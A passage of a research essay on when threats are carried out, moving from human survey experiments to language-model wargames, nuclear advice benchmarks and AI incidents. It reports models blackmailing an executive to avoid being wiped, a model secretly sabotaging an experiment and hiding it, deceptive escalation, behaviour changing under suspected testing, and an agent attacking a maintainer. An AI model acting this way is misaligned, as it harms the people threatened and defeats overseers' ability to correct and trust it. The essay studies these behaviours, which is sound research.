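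People might reasonably take a harder line after an attack because it reveals that the opponent is more aggressive than they had thought. The two collision scenarios were meant to rule out this explanation. In both, the Chinese pilot made the same dangerous passes, and whether the planes collided depended only on chance. The two groups had similar beliefs about China's intentions and strength, yet those who read about the death were more willing to use force. However, they were not clearly more willing to accept further deaths or a risk of war.

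In the fifth group's scenario, an American pilot died when a plane crashed in a storm. This did not harden respondents on any of the four measures. People seem to have reacted to losing someone under pressure from an opponent, rather than to the loss alone. After the attack or the collision, respondents gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot.

This complicates Schelling's advice to divide a threat into small steps, because the first step may anger the target as well as convince it. If the anger has the stronger effect, the threatener has hurt a third party and made a concession less likely. However, the experiment measured reactions to a death, and nobody in the scenario had made a specific demand and then punished a refusal. A threat that hasn't been carried out may provoke much less anger.

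Leaders can also resist such anger. Dafoe and colleagues point out that President Kennedy did not retaliate when the Soviets shot down an American plane during the Cuban missile crisis, although military commanders pressed him to. They also list several incidents after which an apology reduced tension.

### Being spared after a concession

A target has no reason to concede if it expects to be harmed anyway. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro studied this in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, using a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. The respondents acted as policy advisers in an imagined crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatened "active measures" against American forces if the US refused.

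The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to act if the United States refused, and how likely it was to act even if the United States gave in.

When China had kept its deal with Vietnam, respondents trusted its assurances more and were about 13% less willing to resist. They did not find its threat any less believable. In the threat game, China's restraint had lowered the harm respondents expected if they conceded, but not if they refused. This supports the earlier argument that threateners gain from a reputation for sparing those who concede.

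Military superiority made China's threat more believable and its assurances less so, but the first effect was about twice as large. On balance, respondents were readier to give in to a stronger China. In Sechser's records, by contrast, states with larger military budgets than their targets succeeded less often. The experimenters assigned strength at random, so determined opponents could not select themselves into the crisis. The contrast therefore supports the idea that selection effects explain much of the poor record of strong states, but it does not prove it. Respondents thought China about as likely as not to act, which left room for strength to make the threat more convincing. When a threat is already certain, extra strength might only add to the target's fear of what comes next.

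Sechser argues that weak states resist strong ones out of concern for reputation. Cebul and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, which is that weak states may expect further demands whatever they do, and so would have nothing to gain by conceding.

### Nuclear threats carried out by a machine

In Schelling's account, people make their threats believable by giving up the power to back down. A leader could do this by letting a computer launch nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand, which could pass launch authority to a junior officer if it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective.

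Their British respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read a second version, in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. Some respondents were told that Putin would make the final decision to launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically once it detected a NATO missile or aircraft.

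The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for defying Russia fell from 54% to 45%. Automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear attack by a further 12.3 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying the threat from 10.9% to 20%.

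Part of that difference may have come from a sentence stressing that a computer, rather than Putin, would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence in a second study, with about 1,060 people. Automation still made the threat more believable, but no longer had a statistically clear effect on people's willingness to defy it.

The third study used the milder wording with 117 members of the British Parliament, who are much closer to the people who would face such a decision.

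| Judgement by members of Parliament | Vague warning | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if defied | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of a nuclear launch by accident | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians thought an attack was almost equally likely whether the threat was automated or under human control, but they were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

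The evidence that automation makes a threat more believable is therefore weaker than the first study suggests. The scenario also removed a serious reason for doubt by having British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system was switched on. A real target might suspect a bluff or a hidden override. The public thought an automated system was more likely to launch by mistake, but the politicians did not, so the people who would have to respond may worry less about accidents than voters do.

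### From the survey to the crisis

Survey respondents risk nothing by voting to stand firm, so the percentages would probably change in a real crisis, especially if the respondents' own families were in danger. The comparisons between groups are more reliable, because respondents in every group were equally safe. An experiment can therefore show that a record of restraint makes concessions more likely, but not how many governments would concede.

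The results also depend on who answers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which leaders and ordinary people reacted in the same direction over 98% of the time, though other studies have found larger gaps on nuclear questions. Cebul and colleagues expect experienced leaders to think further ahead than the public, so the public may pay too little attention to what happens after a concession.

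All three groups of researchers asked people to imagine being threatened. Their surveys help to predict how often targets refuse, but no participant had to decide, as the threatener, what to do after a refusal. The closest evidence here on that decision comes from the games with money.

### Putting a bystander at risk

None of these games reproduces a threat against a third party. In Henrich and colleagues' three-player game, the third player punishes the person who behaved badly by making them lose money, whereas a hostage-taker hurts someone who has done nothing. People who gladly punish a mean proposer might refuse to harm a bystander, or they might harm one to hurt the target.

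Ethical rules make this hard to test with serious harm. Everyone involved, including the bystander, must consent and be free to leave. A threat to hurt a hostage is much weaker if the hostage can leave, and the target may feel little responsibility for a bystander who accepted the risk for a fee. Researchers could pretend to hurt the bystander, as Stanley Milgram did with fake electric shocks in his obedience experiments of the 1960s. But that can distress participants who believe they have caused real pain, and those who see through the pretence will not behave as they would if the harm were real.

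A milder test could use money. An experimenter could give a bystander 10 dollars and let one player threaten to destroy it unless another player hands over 5 dollars. If that player refused, the threatener would have to pay 2 dollars to carry out the threat. Some threateners could play once in secret and others repeatedly under a recognisable name. Comparing how often each group carried out its threats would help to separate spite from concern for reputation. The experimenter could also increase the bystander's loss while keeping the threatener's payment at 2 dollars, a condition missing from the high-stakes ultimatum games.

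## Tests of language models and incidents in use

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the threatener in an experiment without hurting anyone, and researchers can repeat the same scenario thousands of times. Researchers can therefore test behaviour that ethical rules prevent them from testing in people. But most tests so far record only whether a model makes a threat, and hardly any let it choose what to do after the target refuses.

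### A simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed test of threats between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both sides assessed the crisis and predicted the other's next move. Then, at the same time, each gave a public signal of what it would do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough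 lead won the game.

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". GPT-5.2 made 241 of them, Claude made 34, and Gemini made the remaining ten. GPT-5.2 made about seven times as many threats as Claude, but it also played more turns, so its rate per turn was closer to five times Claude's. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of all threats, and the rates for GPT-5.2 (27%) and Claude (29%) were almost the same.

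These percentages don't show how well the threats worked, because opponents might have de-escalated on some of those turns anyway. De-escalating also usually meant fighting less hard. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

### Whether the models did what they announced

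Payne counted an action as matching the signal if the two were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action more aggressive | Action less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

These figures don't measure how often models carried out threats, because a signal announced the model's move for that turn whatever the opponent did, while a threat depends on the opponent's response. After 208 of the 285 conditional threats, the opponent maintained or raised its level of aggression, but the table does not show what the threatener did next.

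Payne describes Claude as reliable when little was at stake and deceptive once the crisis turned nuclear. Claude's action matched its signal in 84% of cases below 200 points. Between 200 and 500 points, however, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced, as did 60% of those above 500.

The scoring probably exaggerates this contrast. The mild options are close together, so a model could announce limited sanctions (20 points), order limited air strikes (60 points) and still count as having kept its word. The nuclear options are at least 50 points apart, so a match nearly always required the exact option announced. Payne also seems to group the cases by what Claude did, not by what it announced. If Claude announced a nuclear strike and then did very little, the bluff would be counted among the mild actions. We therefore can't tell from these figures how often Claude bluffed about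 grave threats.

One option, a "Strategic Nuclear Threat", which meant targeting the enemy's major cities and demanding surrender, comes close to a threat against third parties. Payne's percentages imply that models reached or exceeded this level 18 times (nine for Claude, five for GPT-5.2 and four for Gemini), counting each model in each game separately. The only model to attack the cities deliberately was Gemini, which did so once, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions said that the side that struck first would probably survive.

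One in 18 would be a follow-through rate of about 6%, but the game's rules make that figure hard to interpret. The more aggressive action gained territory, so a threat could win the game even if the opponent did not intend to yield. In one game, GPT-5.2 was losing to Claude near the deadline, threatened Claude's cities and won outright, so it never had to decide whether to destroy them.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games. When there was a deadline, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every game. Payne suggests that training to avoid harm had given the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. Compellent threats usually have deadlines, so a model's restraint in open-ended games may be weak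 evidence of how it would handle such threats.

### Credibility between models

The models kept track of whether their opponents did what they announced. In the open-ended games, Claude repeatedly concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. In the games with deadlines, GPT-5.2 began to act on its threats, and opponents then rated its resolve as highly credible 67% of the time, up from 43%. Over the whole tournament, opponents took Claude's threats more seriously than GPT-5.2's, but Claude's threats led to de-escalation barely more often. If a reputation for carrying out threats made later threats more effective, the effect was too small to show in these results.

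Payne also concluded that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it. In a game between two copies of Claude, each believed the other's threats and responded by escalating. The game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and was over by turn 7.

The conclusion that believable threats speed up a conflict rests on three games in which models played copies of themselves. The Claude game supports it, but the other two are evidence against it. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but in 40 turns they went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The two copies of Gemini trusted each other least, and they made their first nuclear move on turn 1. The Claude and GPT-5.2 games also used different scenarios. The Claude game therefore shows that believable threats can speed up a conflict, but not that they usually do.

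### Why the models escalated

At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of Payne's games. That figure made headlines, but it sounds less extreme as a rate per move. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 95% of games would include one.

The simulation itself, rather than the models, caused some of the escalation. To imitate the confusion of war, it sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level action with one to three steps more aggressive an action, and never with a milder one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 of these accidents. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars.

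The accidents also affected the record of whether models acted as they had signaled. In one of its last moves, GPT-5.2 signaled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised the action to 1,000. Payne presents this move as a surprise attack.

The instructions may also have pushed the models towards escalation. One scenario included a warning that backing down would lead many allies to defect. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. That is a good reason to doubt that the roles caused the differences between models, but it doesn't explain why none of them ever made a concession.

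Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' failure to de-escalate to their training texts. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve at length but contain little on how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts only in private meetings that the training texts don't cover.

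In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that models escalate in wargames because of how the games are designed. In their own wargame, two AI-run nuclear states with a border dispute found ways to avoid war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the result was nuclear war. The researchers ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they do not claim to have settled the question. If models escalate because they have a fixed goal, the games in which they escalated may be more relevant to studying threats, since a threatener by definition has a demand it wants met.

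All three companies have released newer models since Payne's tournament, and nobody seems to have repeated the game with them. Other simulations give mixed results. In an early one, Rivera and colleagues tested five models in 2024. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). In the simulations that RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes, nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining.

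### Threatening and using nuclear weapons

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and eight models advised a state on what to do. The models included GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than those Payne used. They could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

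Depending on the model, 8% to 22% of the answers were nuclear threats. Fewer than 2% were nuclear use, and Claude never chose it. The models may make nuclear threats more readily than governments do, but the comparison is rough because every question described a crisis or conflict and offered a nuclear threat as one of five options.

Nobody in these scenarios refuses to give in to a threat, so the models never have to choose between carrying it out and backing down. The gap between threats and use therefore doesn't show that the models mostly bluff, since a model that recommends a threat might recommend either course if the threat failed.

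The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The advice also varied by country. Averaged across models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of the advice to North Korea and about 10% of the advice to the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

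The same model can threaten nuclear war in one run and recommend restraint in the next, so a target would have trouble learning from the model's past behaviour.

### Blackmail to avoid being replaced

The best-known test of threats by AI against a person is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from 2025. The company gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex", an AI agent that managed email at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. that day and was having an affair. Anthropic counted how often each model used the affair to try to stop the wipe.

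| Model | Share of 100 runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

A small change to the instructions raised Llama's rate to 12%.

Anthropic designed the scenario to make blackmail look like the only option. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the rest of the board could not be reached, and his likely successors agreed with him. The model was also instructed to serve American interests, which the company in the scenario was about to stop prioritizing. In a version where the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict with its goal, none of the models blackmailed anyone. The high rates therefore show how often models resorted to blackmail when they seemed to have no alternative, and are weak evidence of how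 often they would do so in an ordinary office.

The test measured only whether the model made a threat. Kyle never wrote back to refuse, so the model never had to decide whether to expose him. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 considered telling Kyle's wife or the whole company at once, but instead used the secret as leverage by sending Kyle a veiled threat. The demonstration does not show what the model would have done if the threat had failed.

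Alex would also have had trouble carrying out its threat. If Kyle refused to back down, the model would no longer exist after five o'clock. It would have to expose the affair before then, when Kyle might still change his mind, or schedule messages to go out automatically. It would also have no later threats to make, and so no reputation to protect. This is almost a pure case of the one-off threat that game theorists say nobody should carry out. Adding an email in which Kyle refuses would test that prediction.

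Most of the harm would have fallen on Kyle, the person being threatened. A threat to publish a customer's medical records unless Kyle cancelled the wipe would more closely resemble hostage-taking. Models may be less likely to harm an innocent customer than the man who is about to delete them, or they may give less weight to harm to someone who appears only as a name in a file.

### Newer models

Anthropic treated the blackmail as a fault to correct in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was one of several problems found when the company assessed the Claude 4 models during their training. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. This is good news, but the scenario has been public since 2025, so a newer model could have learned to avoid blackmail in this scenario, or to recognise it, without becoming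 less willing to make threats in general.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other kinds of failure in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes four, none of which is blackmail. In one, a model worked as a research agent at an AI company and objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own internal states. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

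An agent with enough access can get what it wants without making threats. Gemini replaced a file and reported that all had gone well, rather than threatening to spoil the experiment unless the researchers cancelled it. A threat would have revealed its intentions to people who could take away its permissions. If future AI systems have similar access, counts of explicit threats may miss much of the harm they do to get their way.

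The searches were designed to find failures, and Lynch and colleagues warn against using them to rank models. They ran each scenario only 20 times per model and adjusted the details to suit some models.

### Role-play and awareness of being tested

A model in an experiment may treat the scenario as a story. An email agent that learns of an affair a few hours before its own deletion is in a situation that resembles a thriller, and models' training data includes many thrillers. League and Dawson saw a related problem in a set of Napoleonic wargames. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier, and the model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation.

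Role-play can still do harm, because an agent that plays a blackmailer and has real access to email can send real threats. It is more useful to ask whether the cues that prompt such a role would occur in ordinary use. Anthropic thought its exact scenarios were unlikely to happen, but expected the risk of similar ones to grow as more companies gave agents more tasks.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic asked Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved more when it concluded that the situation was real than when it concluded that it was in a test. For that model, test results could underestimate the danger.

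Gemini 3.1 Pro did not show the same pattern in the sabotage scenario. It remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, and it secretly interfered in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. There are too few runs to show a difference between the two groups. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, so researchers can't rule out suspicion by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test.

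Human players have a similar problem, since they know that the war in a wargame isn't real. But researchers can compare their answers with what governments did in real crises. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models, between the moves of eight of them in a game about Greenland and what states did in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. There is almost no real record to compare with the threats that models make on their own behalf.

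### Spite, sadism and punitiveness

A threatener that enjoys hurting people, or that strongly wants to punish defiance, will carry out threats that a selfish one would drop. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposed that the Center on Long-Term Risk identify the properties that make AI systems more likely to take part in catastrophic conflict, find ways to measure them, and test current models for them.

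The Center on Long-Term Risk has since moved from measuring such traits to studying how they arise and how to steer them. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* names spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as traits of particular concern, because they could lead an AI to create suffering even outside a conflict. The agenda contains no estimates of how common these traits are in today's models.

The agenda's main idea is that a model learns "personas", groups of traits that tend to occur together in its training text. Training that rewards one trait can then bring out others from the same group. For example, some models became broadly malicious after researchers trained them to express unpopular tastes in art, or after they learned to cheat at their tasks. A developer could therefore make a model spiteful without training it on spite.

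For the same reason, punishing spiteful answers may not be enough. Developers can train a model only in a limited range of situations, and these are unlikely to include a refused threat with vast stakes. The agenda warns that simple training against bad behaviour might teach a model to hide it. Strict instructions to behave well can also backfire, it warns, because if training accidentally rewards a lapse, the model learns to misbehave despite its instructions.

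A technique called inoculation prompting tries to avoid this. During training, developers add an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the examples that contain it. The model can then learn that it behaves this way when asked, rather than that it is the kind of model that behaves this way in general. The behaviour should become rarer once developers remove the request after training. The Center on Long-Term Risk has worked on the method, but no one has tested whether it would stop a model from carrying out a threat out of spite.

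One commenter on *A case for model persona research* argued that current models can still play any character, much as people can act a part, but that their central character is less firmly fixed than a person's. If so, a user's instructions or a long, hostile negotiation could bring out a vengeful persona in a model even if its developer had given it a kind and patient default.

The experiment with a bystander's 10 dollars, played once and in secret, would directly measure spite in models. Researchers could repeat it with thousands of demands and victims. The model might realise that the bystander did not exist, but researchers could at least compare models and check whether a training method changed the result. Some researchers have already tested models as the targets of threats, including threats against surrogate goals.

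### Threats outside the laboratory

Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users soon after its release in early 2023. No criminal had told it to make threats, so the model produced the wording itself. But it could only write replies in a chat window, so it could not carry out the threats.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported a far more serious case, in which a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped decide which files to steal, analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

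In this case, a person chose to commit extortion and the AI did much of the work. The patients and others named in the files were third parties, as at Vastaamo. Anthropic did not report how many organisations paid or whether the criminal published anything, so the case provides no evidence on how often such threats are carried out. It does show how AI could increase the number of threats, because one person could research many victims at once and decide how much to demand from each. More people would then be harmed even if the same proportion of threats were carried out.

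When Anthropic published its blackmail tests in 2025, it knew of no case in which a deployed model had chosen such behaviour for itself. One followed in February 2026, after an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on the OpenClaw software, submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him personally. Lynch and colleagues describe the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

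By their account, the agent chose the attack, although a person had set it up and given it the freedom to publish. It published the article without first making a threat, so the maintainer had no demand to refuse and no chance to avoid the article by giving in. The case therefore shouldn't count toward the rate at which threats are carried out. If he expected more articles, the first one could still have worked as a threat, much like the first batch of stolen records that an extortionist puts online. He was both the target and the victim, and the agent gave up almost nothing by publishing the article.

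## How far human records apply to advanced AI systems

States seem to have carried out a third or more of the threats their targets refused, and ransomware gangs probably a smaller share. Neither figure is a forecast for advanced AI systems, which may differ from people in most of the factors that lead a threatener to follow through. Clifton, who proposed studying the human cases in a research agenda, called it unclear how informative they would be. In the same agenda, Clifton expected AI to change how well agents can make believable commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and predict one another.

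Some human evidence may still apply to AI systems, because people may supervise them and decide how they bargain. Systems that learn by imitating people, or by competing with other agents, could also pick up human habits, such as rejecting an unfair offer even when accepting it would leave them better off. It is safer to check whether each cause that leads people to carry out threats also applies to AI systems than to assume that AI systems would carry them out at the same rate.

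In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the fullest recent survey of conflict between AI systems, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect coercion to target people directly, or the AI systems that act for them, for example by hacking a system to cut its computing resources. They warn that if AI improves cyberattacks faster than defences, coercion could become easier, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect.

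### Commitment and inspection

People have few reliable ways to bind themselves to a threat, and the law seldom helps. Clifton points out that a threatener typically can't ask publicly to be jailed for not carrying out the threat. A software agent might commit itself by rewriting its own code or by building a successor whose goal is to carry out the threat. If the target can read the code, it has good reason to believe the threat.

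The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how readable code can make promises believable. Two programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each normally does better by betraying the other. Each program reads the other's code, cooperates if the two programs are identical, and otherwise betrays. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so both cooperate. A program could just as easily check whether its counterpart will pay, and hurt a third party if it won't. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that conditional commitments can support both precise promises and precise threats.

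The same ability to make binding commitments could also prevent harm. Systems could bind themselves to a peace treaty, and targets could commit to refusing threats. In theory, if commitments were perfect and everyone could see them in time, no threats would be carried out, because one side would always give way.

The danger may be greatest when AI systems can make more believable commitments, but not completely believable ones. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a later essay on AI systems whose general abilities match or exceed humans', Clifton argues that somewhat more believable commitments could embolden agents to threaten more often and so increase the total losses. Internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supported this. In an invented example, ten agents each commit to a threat and targets refuse 60% of the time, so six threats end in harm. If 50 agents can commit,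 and targets refuse only 30% of the time because they are more easily convinced, 15 threats end in harm. The harm disappears only if targets stop refusing altogether, or if threateners expect refusal and stop making threats.

If AI systems can inspect each other, they should have fewer conflicts caused by misjudging each other's resolve. But an agent might hesitate to reveal everything, because doing so could expose a weakness. Clifton suggests that two agents could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the agents need to reach a deal.

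The idea that AI systems could cooperate by reading each other's code is still mostly theory. Tennenholtz's programs fail to cooperate if their code differs by a single character. In later experiments with language models that could read each other's programs, some agents cooperated and others deceived, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). Even honest code may not show what a system will do. Clifton gives the example of two robots that each have to press a button. Even if one robot's program has a clear output, the other robot cannot be sure that the arm will obey it.

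Clifton also gives reasons why very capable systems might not use these methods. An agent in a close race may not have time to make itself transparent. Systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival. Some may be so complex that others can learn how they would react only by running resource-intensive simulations of them. Inspection also doesn't fully solve commitment races, because agents may still have to commit before they know what others have done.

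### Cheaper harm and larger harm

In the threat game described earlier, a committed threatener gained 5 from each concession and lost 2 each time it followed through. If the loss is *k* instead, the threatener breaks even when *k*/(5 + *k*) of its targets concede.

| Threatener's loss from following through | Concessions needed to break even | Threats carried out at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% |
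| 2 | 29% | 71% |
| 20 | 80% | 20% |

If AI makes it possible to inflict harm with very few resources, committed threats can benefit the threatener even when nearly every target refuses, so refusal alone would be a weak defence. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which tested coercion between AI agents, reports that target agents called the threat irrelevant in 77% of the cases where they rejected the threatener's demand. Refusing this firmly discourages threats only if threateners lose enough by carrying them out, or notice soon enough that the threats are not working.

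Ransomware gangs seem to drop most of their threats when victims refuse to pay, even though publishing the files takes almost no effort. This is somewhat reassuring, but it happens partly because gang members lose interest and move on to the next victim. An AI system could publish every file automatically, and it would have to if it had bound itself in code to do so.

However, creating enormous numbers of suffering minds would take computing power and energy that the threatener could have used for its own goals. A system that threatens to devote a tenth of its resources to this has to give up that tenth if the target refuses and it carries out the threat. The threats that take the fewest resources to carry out may therefore be small ones, or ones that use a weapon the threatener has already built.

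Larger losses also give both sides more reason to settle. Threateners may carry out a smaller share of graver threats, but that doesn't mean less suffering, as the earlier table of bluffers showed.

### Reputation, courts and allies

AI agents may deal with one another thousands of times a day, which would make a reputation more valuable. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that others can learn how it has behaved. They acknowledge that an agent could use this system to build a reputation for carrying out threats. They expect this to be a poor strategy in many cases, because the agent would have to spend resources on inflicting the harm and then escape punishment for it.

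That argument is strongest for ordinary commercial agents under human law. Identifiers would let courts trace an extortionist, much as American police traced kidnappers in the 1930s, and would move the threatener towards the bottom row of the table. The argument is weaker for an agent that can copy itself and discard its name, and weaker still in a confrontation that decides who controls most of the world's resources, since the winner may have little to fear from anyone afterwards.

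Powerful AI systems may also not be subject to any court. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought on how groups with different values might share the future, expresses doubt that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. A group that expects to gain from making threats has a reason to reject such a system.

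Without a court, the main restraint on an AI system would be retaliation by other powerful agents. In *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Perkovich (2017) concludes that the most important obstacle to nuclear coercion is the international penalties a country expects if it uses the weapons first. Nuclear states depend on trade and allies, which other countries can withdraw. An AI system that could run its own factories and defend itself would have less to lose, although rivals of similar strength might still combine against it.

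### Spite and error

An AI system did not evolve in competition with hostile neighbours, so it need not share the human desire for revenge. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton write in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that a general wish to harm others is rare even in humans, but the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous.

Training could still produce spite. If developers keep whichever agent scores best relative to its rivals, an agent that gives up one point to take three from a rival gains two points on that rival. An agent that learns from people may also copy their habit of retaliating even when it does them no good.

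Macé and colleagues describe a subtler problem with punishments that work. Suppose agents in training learn to cooperate because each would punish betrayal forever. No agent betrays another, so none carries out the punishment, and training never corrects its harshness. The same could happen with threats. If targets in training always give in, the threatener gets no feedback on what it would do after a refusal. It might then face its first real refusal after its developers have released it.

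Even mild spite could lead an AI system to carry out a threat. In the threat game, if the threat is carried out, the threatener loses 2 and the target loses 10. A threatener that values each unit of the target's loss at more than a fifth of a unit of its own gain will therefore follow through, even without a commitment or an audience. Macé and colleagues add that spite could stop AI systems that share human values from forming alliances to deter those that don't.

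AI may be able to reduce error more than the other causes of threats being carried out. Hammond and colleagues note that a sufficiently robust system could take in more information than a human leader, consider more outcomes and judge its own uncertainty better. Such a system might recognise a false alarm, or see that a target was about to concede.

But a threat that nobody can call off is more believable, so a threatener has a reason to remove the people who could correct a mistake. Keeping those people in place may not be enough. In Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it instead. Hammond and colleagues also warn that in a network of agents, a few commitments could trigger others and spread the damage. An order to stop could arrive too late if the exchange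 took seconds.

### Settling by simulated conflict

The hopeful case starts from the fact that fighting wastes resources. Clifton uses an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell to illustrate a way to avoid this waste. Two countries dispute a territory that is worth *d* to each and cannot be divided. Country A would win a war with probability *p*, and each country would lose *c* by fighting, whoever won. If both trust a war simulator that gives A the same probability of winning, they can run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner.

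The table shows the average payoffs, with an example in which the territory is worth 100, A would win 70% of wars, and a war costs each side 20.

| What the countries do | A's payoff | B's payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both surrender | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Only A fights | *d* | 0 | 100 and 0 |
| Only B fights | 0 | *d* | 0 and 100 |
| Both fight a real war | *pd* − *c* | (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* | 50 and 10 |
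| Both accept a simulated war | *pd* | (1 − *p*)*d* | 70 and 30 |

Each country has the same chance of getting the territory as in a real war, and each saves 20. Advanced AI systems might be able to build such a simulator and check that it was fair, which human governments have never managed.

The loser of a simulated conflict still has to hand over the territory. If B loses the simulation, it might prefer a real war, which is worth 10 to it, to getting nothing. Simulated conflict therefore works only if both sides can commit to accepting the result, and the same ability to commit makes threats more dangerous.

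The two countries also have to agree on the odds. Each may have secret weapons and a reason to exaggerate its strength. An outsider could estimate the odds, but the countries might then argue about whom to trust and what evidence to use. Clifton worries that this could lead to one bargaining problem after another.

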